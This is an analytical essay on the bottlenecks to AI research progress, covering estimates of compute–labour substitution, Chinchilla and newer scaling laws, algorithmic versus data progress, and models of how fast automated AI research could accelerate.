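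A ratio that drifts over time does bias the estimates. If it tripled while labour became ten times as expensive relative to compute, the raw-compute estimate would rise from 2.58 to about 3.06, and compute and labour would still look like close substitutes. If the ratio drifted in the same way with training compute held constant, the frontier-scale estimate would rise from −0.10 to about 0.38, and the inputs would then seem partly substitutable instead of impossible to substitute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

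Because the raw-compute estimate sets K to T/3, it measures how training compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper. Laboratories might have trained larger models because larger models worked better and investors would pay for them, regardless of what researchers cost. In that case, the estimate is weak evidence about whether compute can replace people in research.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

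| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. It is below 1, which would make the two inputs complements and limit research effort to about 300 times today's level, assuming equal weights. Its margin of error includes 1, however. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out values below 1.

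Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate of σ. Adding it changes the estimate a great deal, which seems to favour the frontier-scale version. But training compute is also implicitly part of the quantity they are trying to explain, so adding it would probably change the estimate even if the raw-compute version were right.

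These results are therefore only weak evidence for either answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Lacking better evidence, Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation and allows a range from 0 to 0.83, only the top of which overlaps with Davidson's range.

### Judgement, checking and parallel work

Researchers and chips may not be the only limits. AI can supply a lot of labour without supplying every skill that research needs, and some skills are harder to replace than others.

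The evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. They also cite *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), in which Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both judgement and execution when AI systems attempted research on their own. According to the reports that developers published with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but solved few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues consider these results hard to place on a common scale.

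*TasteVal* can't settle the question because it gave models a fixed problem and a score to improve. A model can be very good at that and still be poor at choosing which problems are worth solving. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects this difference to last. In his Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that agents will do well at improving single measures, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also argues that the intuition of a few such people will be among the final bottlenecks.

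Checking results is a related limit. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that the biases of a model's copies are highly correlated, so having another copy check the work may not solve the problem. If people have to check everything, their time could become the scarce input even when AI does all the rest. This limit should matter least for work such as making code run faster, where a test quickly shows whether a change helped.

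Some research steps also have to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place, test them and then start again. Similarly, more chips allow more AI experiments at once, but they don't shorten a training run whose steps must follow one another.

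Trammell treats the ability to divide and coordinate research as a separate input. By the law of the minimum, useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and chips or the means of using them in parallel. Better coordination tools can raise the limit, and AI systems have advantages here because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their notes without training. But their shared biases are a disadvantage. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

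There is little direct evidence on how much running more agents in parallel helps. In OpenAI's tests of GPT‑5.6, using four agents instead of one raised scores from 90.4 to 92.2 percent on a web-browsing test, from 71.2 to 74.3 percent on a security test and from 88.8 to 91.9 percent on a command-line test. These gains are small for four times as many agents, but two of the scores were already close to the maximum and none of the tests involved AI research. Lambert thinks most researchers could manage three or four agents well, some could manage 30 or 40, and very few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. This limit would matter less if AI systems could plan the work themselves.

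### Randomising budgets

An experiment inside a laboratory could answer the question about chips and researchers much more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. With two levels of each, this would be the factorial experiment that ecologists use. Randomisation would solve a problem that Whitfill and Wu could not avoid, because a team's budget would no longer depend on its wages, its prospects or the size of the models it trains.

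Such an experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also propose two cheaper versions. One varies AI labour instead of human labour. The laboratory would have to run the extra AI researchers on chips from outside the team's experimental budget, because otherwise adding labour would reduce the compute left for experiments. The other version, the cheapest, is the survey that asks managers about doubling researchers, compute or both.

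The survey needs its third question because doubling research effort may not double progress. The test for synergy on a logarithmic scale accounts for this by multiplying the effects of doubling each input alone and comparing the product with the effect of doubling both. If the constant-elasticity formula holds, σ is below 1 when the product is smaller than the joint effect, equal to 1 when they are the same, and above 1 when the product is larger.

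For example, suppose a manager expects progress to be 1.15 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.35 times with twice the compute and 1.6 times with both. The product of the first two figures is 1.55, which is less than 1.6, so the inputs look like complements. If the manager had said 1.4 for compute, the product would be 1.61 and the inputs would look like substitutes. Few managers can estimate progress precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

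Larger changes would help a great deal. The table shows their effect on research effort if compute is weighted at two-thirds and labour at one-third.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Compute × 2 | Product | Labour × 10 | Compute × 10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 20 |

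For doublings, the products are compared with 2, and all but the first are close to it. For tenfold increases, they are compared with 10 and range from 1 to 20. A survey that asked managers about having ten times as many researchers would therefore distinguish the possibilities far better, though managers would have less experience to base their answers on. An experiment with AI labour could make changes of this size at a reasonable cost.

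As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed these experiments as data they would like to have, and Whitfill and Wu had said they planned randomised trials. *TasteVal* is probably the closest published result. It varied how much a model thought while keeping the chip budget the same. A similar study that also varied the number of chips would supply the missing treatments, at least for small problems. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for a fixed period to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

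A trial that adds only researchers and compute could still miss another limit, just as trials that added only nitrogen and phosphorus missed the shortage of iron in streams. If a team got more of both and its progress hardly changed, the cause might be too few people to check results or too little work that can be done in parallel. Also giving some teams extra reviewers would help separate these explanations, but it would raise the number of treatments from four to eight.

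## Applying the test to data, training compute and algorithms

Laboratories turn algorithms, data and training compute into models, and the evidence on this step is much better than the evidence on researchers and experiments. Developers have trained hundreds of language models with different mixes of size and data, a kind of scan that ecologists rarely have time to run. The results clearly show that size and data are co-limiting. The evidence on algorithms is less direct, but it suggests that many past improvements helped as much as they did only because training compute was growing.

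### The Chinchilla law

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so a lower loss is better. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls predictably as models grow. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training over 400 models. The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The best results came from increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The researchers then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed an earlier model, Gopher, which had used about the same compute with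 four times as many parameters and about a fifth as many tokens.

They described the results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

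The coefficients they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a graph in the 2022 paper and got a much better fit with

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Their original coefficients implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. Correcting them lowers it to about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. The corrected coefficients are still uncertain, so small differences between the size and data terms mean little.

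The table shows what the corrected formula predicts for a model like Chinchilla when size, data or both grow tenfold.

| Change | Size term | Data term | Loss | Cut in loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 | |
| Size × 10 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 | 29% |
| Data × 10 | 0.082 | 0.032 | 1.931 | 27% |
| Both × 10 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 | 56% |

Each input helps on its own, so this is independent co-limitation. But increasing either one alone can lower the loss only so far. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still have a loss of 1.892, which is higher than the loss from increasing both model size and the amount of text tenfold.

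The formula closely resembles the ecologists' additive model. Loss corresponds to the time that one unit of growth needs, the floor corresponds to the fixed time, and each input has its own term in the sum. The main difference is that the exponents are smaller. Ten times as much of an input cuts its term by only about 55 percent, compared with 90 percent for a nutrient in the additive model, so returns to a single input fade more gradually.

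If the law's two exponents are equal, the combinations of model size and data that give the same loss follow the constant-elasticity formula, with q equal to minus the exponent. An exponent of about 0.36 then gives a σ of about 0.74, which makes size and data complements. An infinitely large model could match Chinchilla's loss with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, so increasing size can reduce the data needed by a factor of about seven at most. Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI* summarises a talk that calls the gain in data efficiency from infinite parameters marginal.

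The ecologists' classification rules would misclassify this case. If performance is one divided by the loss above the floor, making the model ten times larger raises performance by 40 percent, using ten times the data raises it by just under 38 percent, and doing both raises it by 127 percent. With a threshold of 38.5 percent, only increasing size counts as helping on its own, so the rules would classify the case as serial limitation, even though the two inputs play almost identical roles in the formula.

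### Training compute and text

A laboratory buys compute rather than buying parameters directly. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters or ten times the tokens requires ten times the compute, and both together require a hundred times as much.

The test gives a different result when the inputs are training compute and text. Suppose a laboratory with Chinchilla's compute gets ten times as much text. It can use the extra text only by training a smaller model, and it gains almost nothing because Chinchilla was already close to the best balance between model size and text. More compute would let it train a larger model on the same text, and more of both would let it increase model size and text together.

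| Training compute | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens of text | Loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinchilla | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| × 10 | 1.929 | 1.921 |
| × 1,000 | 1.900 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.817 |

This is serial limitation, with training compute as the first limit and text as the second. The second limit takes effect gradually. A laboratory with no new text still gets about 85 percent of the possible improvement with ten times the compute, and about two-thirds with a thousand times the compute.

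The calculation assumes that the model sees each token once and that the laboratory wants the lowest loss for its training budget. But developers often train smaller models on far more text, because small models cost less to run. Some frontier models have been trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for their size, so a shortage of text can begin to matter much sooner than the table suggests.

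### What newer scaling studies changed

The additive formula implies that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text the model has seen. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 training runs and found that extra parameters are worth more when there is more text. They propose

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. A k below 1 means that increasing model size and training text together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Videau and colleagues estimate k at 0.31 to 0.45 on two large sets of runs. On the original Chinchilla runs and another set called Farseer-code, k is 0.77 to 0.90, so the additive formula still describes Hoffmann and colleagues' models fairly well.

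The new formula predicts better mainly when model size and the amount of training text are far out of balance. On one set of runs, it cut the average error for models well beyond the fitted range from 5.2 to 0.7 percent, though that test used only three models. On the other set, the error fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent.

Changing k doesn't change which mixes of size and text are equally good, so σ still depends on the inner exponents. The fitted exponents imply a σ of about 0.74 on one set of runs and 0.6 on the other. At 0.6, even an infinitely large model would reduce the text needed by only about two-thirds. The newer work therefore still supports joint limitation, and the ceilings may be lower than the Chinchilla coefficients suggest.

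*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) splits model size in the scaling law into width and depth and gives each its own term, so a model can be too shallow as well as too small. These two terms have an exponent of 1, as in the ecologists' additive model. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) concerns the design of the tests. If every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, researchers can't separate their effects, just as they can't separate the effects of nitrogen and phosphorus in a fertiliser trial that always adds the two together.

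The best balance also depends on the algorithm. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that fill in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. For a given compute budget, these models should be smaller and trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio implies. A laboratory that had enough text can therefore run short when it adopts a new algorithm.

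The biggest gap in this work is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much recent progress in AI has come from it, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its scaling laws remain largely unpublished. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success. Small models also stop improving at a much lower level. This suggests serial limitation, with basic training on text first and practice second, but no public experiment has measured how the two combine.

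### Algorithms whose benefit grows with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to over 200 language models and estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The estimate assumes that an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first undid improvements one at a time in a small model based on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave 21.7-fold,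 but the actual combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly did the same job.

They then trained models of several sizes and compared how fast their losses fell as compute grew. Transformers with and without the improvements made after 2017 got better at almost the same rate, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The Transformer improved faster than the LSTM, which needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

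Gundlach and colleagues used the formulas to calculate the saving from one other change, the move from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's. The two recommendations work about equally well for small models, but the difference in how well they work grows with model size.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at the compute levels of 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
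| Changes with a constant saving | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with the scale of training, and together they account for 88 percent of the total, measured logarithmically. For very small training runs, of about 10^16 operations, progress over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion. Researchers have also spent years tuning Transformers and far less time tuning LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two rates by 25 percent in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so their conclusion that scale mattered is more secure than the figure of 352.

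Their total may also understate the role of scale. They count mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grew with compute.

The measured speed of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year with ever more compute and discovers nothing new. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A steady rise in measured efficiency can therefore come from using more compute with existing methods.

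### When better algorithms stop helping

Forecasters often assume that capability C is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. Under C = A × T, a laboratory gains as much from doubling its efficiency as from doubling its compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the laboratory gets more training compute. The table shows the effect of doubling each input, starting from a capability of 100.

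| Change | C = A × T | Extreme case, A starts at half of T | Extreme case, A starts equal to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms × 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Compute × 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Both × 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The last column shows serial limitation, with training compute first. The first two columns are identical, so a laboratory that has always had more compute than its algorithms can use could not tell which of the two models was right until its algorithms caught up.

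The extreme case is too strict to describe the past, since even very small training runs became more efficient. The real pattern seems to lie between the two models. Using earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, and would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the progress at that fixed scale came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

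Cunningham and colleagues also reply to the argument that algorithms need growing compute. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and so had little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, or if someone asked an AI system to improve itself on fixed hardware, the search could turn towards algorithms for small training runs, as it already does in some university laboratories.

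This is a reasonable objection to treating the historical record as a fixed law. It shows that progress with fixed compute could be faster than the record suggests, but not that it would be fast enough to replace the progress that growing compute used to provide. Compute may also affect what researchers can discover. An algorithm that saves little compute in small runs and a great deal in large ones is easy to miss until someone does a large run. A laboratory with fixed compute would miss those discoveries, whatever it chose to look for.

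So far, algorithms and training compute have jointly limited progress, because better algorithms and more compute have each helped. If compute stopped growing, progress would probably come closer to being limited by one input at a time, starting with compute. Nobody knows how much further algorithms could improve before that happened, because leading laboratories have never worked for years with a fixed amount of training compute.

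### Better data or better algorithms

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large fraction of it is, and that few algorithmic changes in recent years had an effect comparable to that of better data. *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, similarly suggests that developers have mostly given models wider and better data, and that models may not have become much better at learning from a given amount of it.

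On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it lets a model learn more from the same text. If so, a fixed supply of text would matter less every year. But it is hard to separate the effects of better learning methods from those of better datasets when estimating an efficiency trend from published models. In a later article for Epoch AI, Ho raised the same possibility as Millidge. The 2024 estimate is therefore weak evidence that algorithms can replace data.

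Patel and Han tested the question more directly in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They ran a factorial experiment with seven public model recipes and seven public text datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, then measured how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests.

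| Recipe | Text | Compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2019 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 2025 | 12 |
| 2025 | 2025 | about 15 |

Either improvement helps alone, which looks like independent co-limitation. If the two gains multiplied, though, the last figure would be 44. The new recipe saves a factor of 3.7 with old text but only about 1.25 with new text, which suggests that better recipes and better text are partly substitutes. The margins of error are wide, and the 1.25 could be anywhere from about 1 to 2.

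Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. This is consistent with the table, since an additive model can explain most of the variation across 49 combinations and still be wrong about the newest recipes combined with the newest data. They trained only one model for each combination, so some of the remaining 12 percent is noise.

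The experiment is strong evidence that better text mattered a great deal for small models, but much weaker evidence about frontier models, because its largest training budget was 10^19 operations, tens of thousands of times less than Chinchilla's. Patel and Han note that much of the work on model design went into making large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure.

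Filtering text better may also become less valuable with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it gains from seeing only the best text, while a large one can learn from worse text too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. So the split between data and recipes could be quite different at a leading laboratory, with recipes mattering more and filtering less.

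### Whether laboratories can make more data

A laboratory that runs short of text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla law to this case by replacing the number of tokens with a smaller "effective" number. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains that the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially in this version. For example, if each pass were worth 90 percent of the one before, endless repetition would be worth as much as one pass through ten times as much fresh text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that would cut the data term by 57 percent. Repetition can therefore postpone the second limit considerably but not remove it.

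Models can also write new training material, which works best where a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) describes how a model can produce many mathematics problems with solutions and keep only those that pass a check. In such fields, a laboratory can turn compute into data, so the two are no longer separate inputs. In other fields, the results are worse. Forethought notes that models often learn less well from purely synthetic data than from a mixture that includes some human writing.

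Forethought's analysis separates three kinds of data shortage. A laboratory may need more data like what it already has (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), or data on skills that its collection doesn't contain (coverage). The Chinchilla law describes a shortage of quantity, which Forethought thinks matters least for AI systems that improve AI, because researchers can use the same text in every experiment.

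Data coverage and quality are harder problems. Models know current methods from millions of human-written articles and programs. If an AI system invented a new method, there would be no such material about it, and the next model would understand it less well. Developers have also improved quality largely by paying experts to record what they know, which stops working once models are better than the experts. Forethought still expects only a slowdown, and would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time a rapid series of software improvements takes.

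Part of that conclusion depends on Forethought's argument that the loss of human data makes every later step harder by about the same proportion, so if each step would otherwise have been faster than the last, it still will be. The argument would fail if that proportion grew with each step, which would happen if checking new material gets harder as models move further beyond what people can judge. There is little evidence either way, since nobody has yet trained a model mainly on research that people can't evaluate.

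In the Transformer article, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that the delay could be longer because much of the knowledge needed to run AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Collecting it could take months, and the first attempt would probably fail. More text from the internet would not fix this shortage of coverage.

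Training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning, show a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Peter McIntyre, who runs one such company, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. He warned that building environments too fast would "just produce slop".

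AI could take over some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues think that spending may increase the supply of practice material more readily than the supply of text, and that AI systems could help design future environments. Automated researchers may also be good at finding better datasets, because they can train small models on different versions and compare the results. These are still expectations, and the published evidence doesn't include a test of how well models learn from environments that AI built without human experts.

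Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, and that by some guesses about a fifth of their compute goes into generating data. The lower spending on data doesn't show that data limits progress less than compute does, because spending understates the limit if a company can't hire as many experts as it needs to produce data.

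The first limit probably differs by field. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, the supply of practice material depends mostly on compute, so a shortage of human data is unlikely to be the first limit. In research planning and other work that takes months to judge, expert knowledge may already be the first limit, and extra compute would help little until someone supplied that knowledge. A trial could test this by giving teams more compute, more expert-built environments, or both, and measuring progress separately in each field.

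## Working out takeoff speed from the answer

If AI does most AI research, the pace will depend on how much research effort grows as AI labour becomes plentiful, and on how fast new ideas get harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* combines the two in an equation for algorithmic efficiency, A:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. F is research effort, which combines experimental compute and labour, and θ is a constant.

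The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. At φ = 1, constant effort keeps efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. Below 1, the percentage falls as efficiency rises, because ideas get harder to find. Above 1, ideas get easier to find, and growth speeds up even with constant effort. The exponent λ describes how much adding parallel effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling effort makes progress only 41 percent faster, because people or AIs working in parallel duplicate some work.

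### Conditions for runaway growth

Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the laboratory's chips stay fixed. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI, so AI labour grows in proportion to A and soon far exceeds human labour. The outcome then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, and research effort eventually grows in proportion to A. The right side of the equation then contains A^φ × A^λ, or A^(φ + λ). If φ + λ is greater than 1, growth accelerates without limit, because each 1% increase in A increases the speed at which A rises by more than 1%.

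If σ is exactly 1, research effort grows only as A^(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on compute. The condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.

If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Near that cap only A^φ still grows, so runaway growth needs φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

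These conditions describe the very long run, so they give the same result for σ = 0.99 as for σ = 0. But with equal weights, the ceiling at σ = 0.99 is 2^99 times the starting level, which no laboratory would ever reach.

The conditions also assume that better algorithms don't let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson argues that they do. If so, both inputs grow with A, research effort grows in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, and the condition is again φ + λ > 1. But this holds only if small experiments are enough. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor, so a laboratory could still run only the same number of full-scale experiments.

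### A timed example

Let φ be 0.4 and λ be 1, and let A start at 1 and grow at a rate of 1 per unit of time. If p is the total exponent on A, the time needed to reach a level X is

(X^(1 − p) − 1) / (1 − p)

| Research effort | Where this happens | p | Time to 10 × A | Time to 1,000 × A | Growth rate at 1,000 × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as A | σ above 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 16 |
| Grows as √A | σ = 1, equal weights | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10 | 0.5 |
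| Doesn't grow | Minimum function, compute scarcer | 0.4 | 5.0 | 103 | 0.016 |

A growth rate of 1 per year means efficiency rises 2.7-fold in a year, which is close to common estimates of recent progress. If the time unit is a year, a thousandfold gain takes a little over two years, ten years or a century. Automating research would probably also raise the starting rate, which would shorten all three times by the same factor.

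Progress accelerates without limit only when effort grows in proportion to A, in which case A mathematically reaches infinity after 2.5 units. When effort grows in proportion to √A, progress slows down, but so gradually that a thousandfold gain still takes only ten units. A takeoff can therefore be fast by ordinary standards without accelerating.

The times to a tenfold gain are much closer together than the times to a thousandfold gain. Someone who watched only the first tenfold gain and didn't know the exact starting rate could easily mistake one case for another.

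At σ = 0.5, with equal weights and balanced inputs at the start, a tenfold gain takes 3.2 units and a thousandfold gain takes 53. Each figure is exactly halfway between the time needed when effort grows in proportion to A and the time needed when effort stays constant. This is because the σ = 0.5 formula adds the wait for labour to the wait for compute, and AI labour removes only the wait for labour.

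### Testing the strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require anyone to know σ. It follows a small gain in algorithmic efficiency around the loop. The gain makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces further gains in efficiency. Progress accelerates if what comes back is larger than what went in:

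(return to research) × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be growing about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. This ratio already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, provided progress has been fairly steady.

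Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One percent more training compute raises the index by about 0.065 points, and ten times as much raises it by about 15. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop then requires each index point to raise research effort by about 15 percent (1/6.5).

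Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported producing about four times as much with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

The arithmetic is right, apart from a small mismatch. The 15 percent is a logarithmic figure, equal to 16.6 percent with compounding, while the 9 percent is about the same either way. The product is 0.56, so the loop is a little more than half as strong as acceleration requires. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over those 16 points.

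### How far the estimate can be trusted

The fourfold gain is probably too high. It is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. In a METR (2026) survey, other technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The survey asked about speed and value separately, because AI users often do extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time. The figures also concern different models, since the fourfold gain comes from the report on Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points describe Opus 4.8.

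Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead estimated the gain from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up nothing else, a Cobb–Douglas function implies that output per researcher rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Raising σ between coding and other work from 0.5 to 2 raises the estimate only from 2.75 to 2.91. If the two are poor substitutes, AI must have sped up coding enormously to explain the eightfold rise, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are good substitutes, a smaller speed-up explains the same rise, because researchers spend more of their time coding.

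Fixed proportions can't explain the eightfold rise. Even if coding took no time, researchers who had spent half their time on other work could at most double that work, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. This is evidence against strict single limitation within a researcher's job, as long as the extra code is useful. Kwa warns that some of it may not be, because AI may write longer programs for the same purpose and people now ask for programs they would never have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is therefore about 2.5.

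Output per researcher also differs from research effort, because effort includes compute. Kwa converts one into the other with a formula that gives labour an elasticity of 0.55. On that basis, a 2.8-fold gain in output per researcher raises research effort by a factor of 1.77, or only 3.6 percent for each index point. Even the reported fourfold gain comes to less than 5 percent per point.

Changing the estimate of algorithmic progress can raise or lower the threshold. The table keeps research effort growing threefold a year and varies only the growth of algorithmic efficiency, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

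| Efficiency growth per year | What it measures | Effort each index point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Basic training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Basic training, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Basic training, used in the calibration | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9 percent estimate would be above the threshold, while Kwa's 3.6 percent would still be well below it. If training compute stopped growing, the figures for small models might be more relevant, and the loop would be much further from accelerating.

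The most serious weakness is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year, while acceleration depends on what the next index point adds. Kwa puts code per contributor at 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Much of the gain is recent, so the latest points have probably added more than the average. If the whole 1.77-fold rise in research effort had come with the last three or four points, the loop would have been strong enough over those points.

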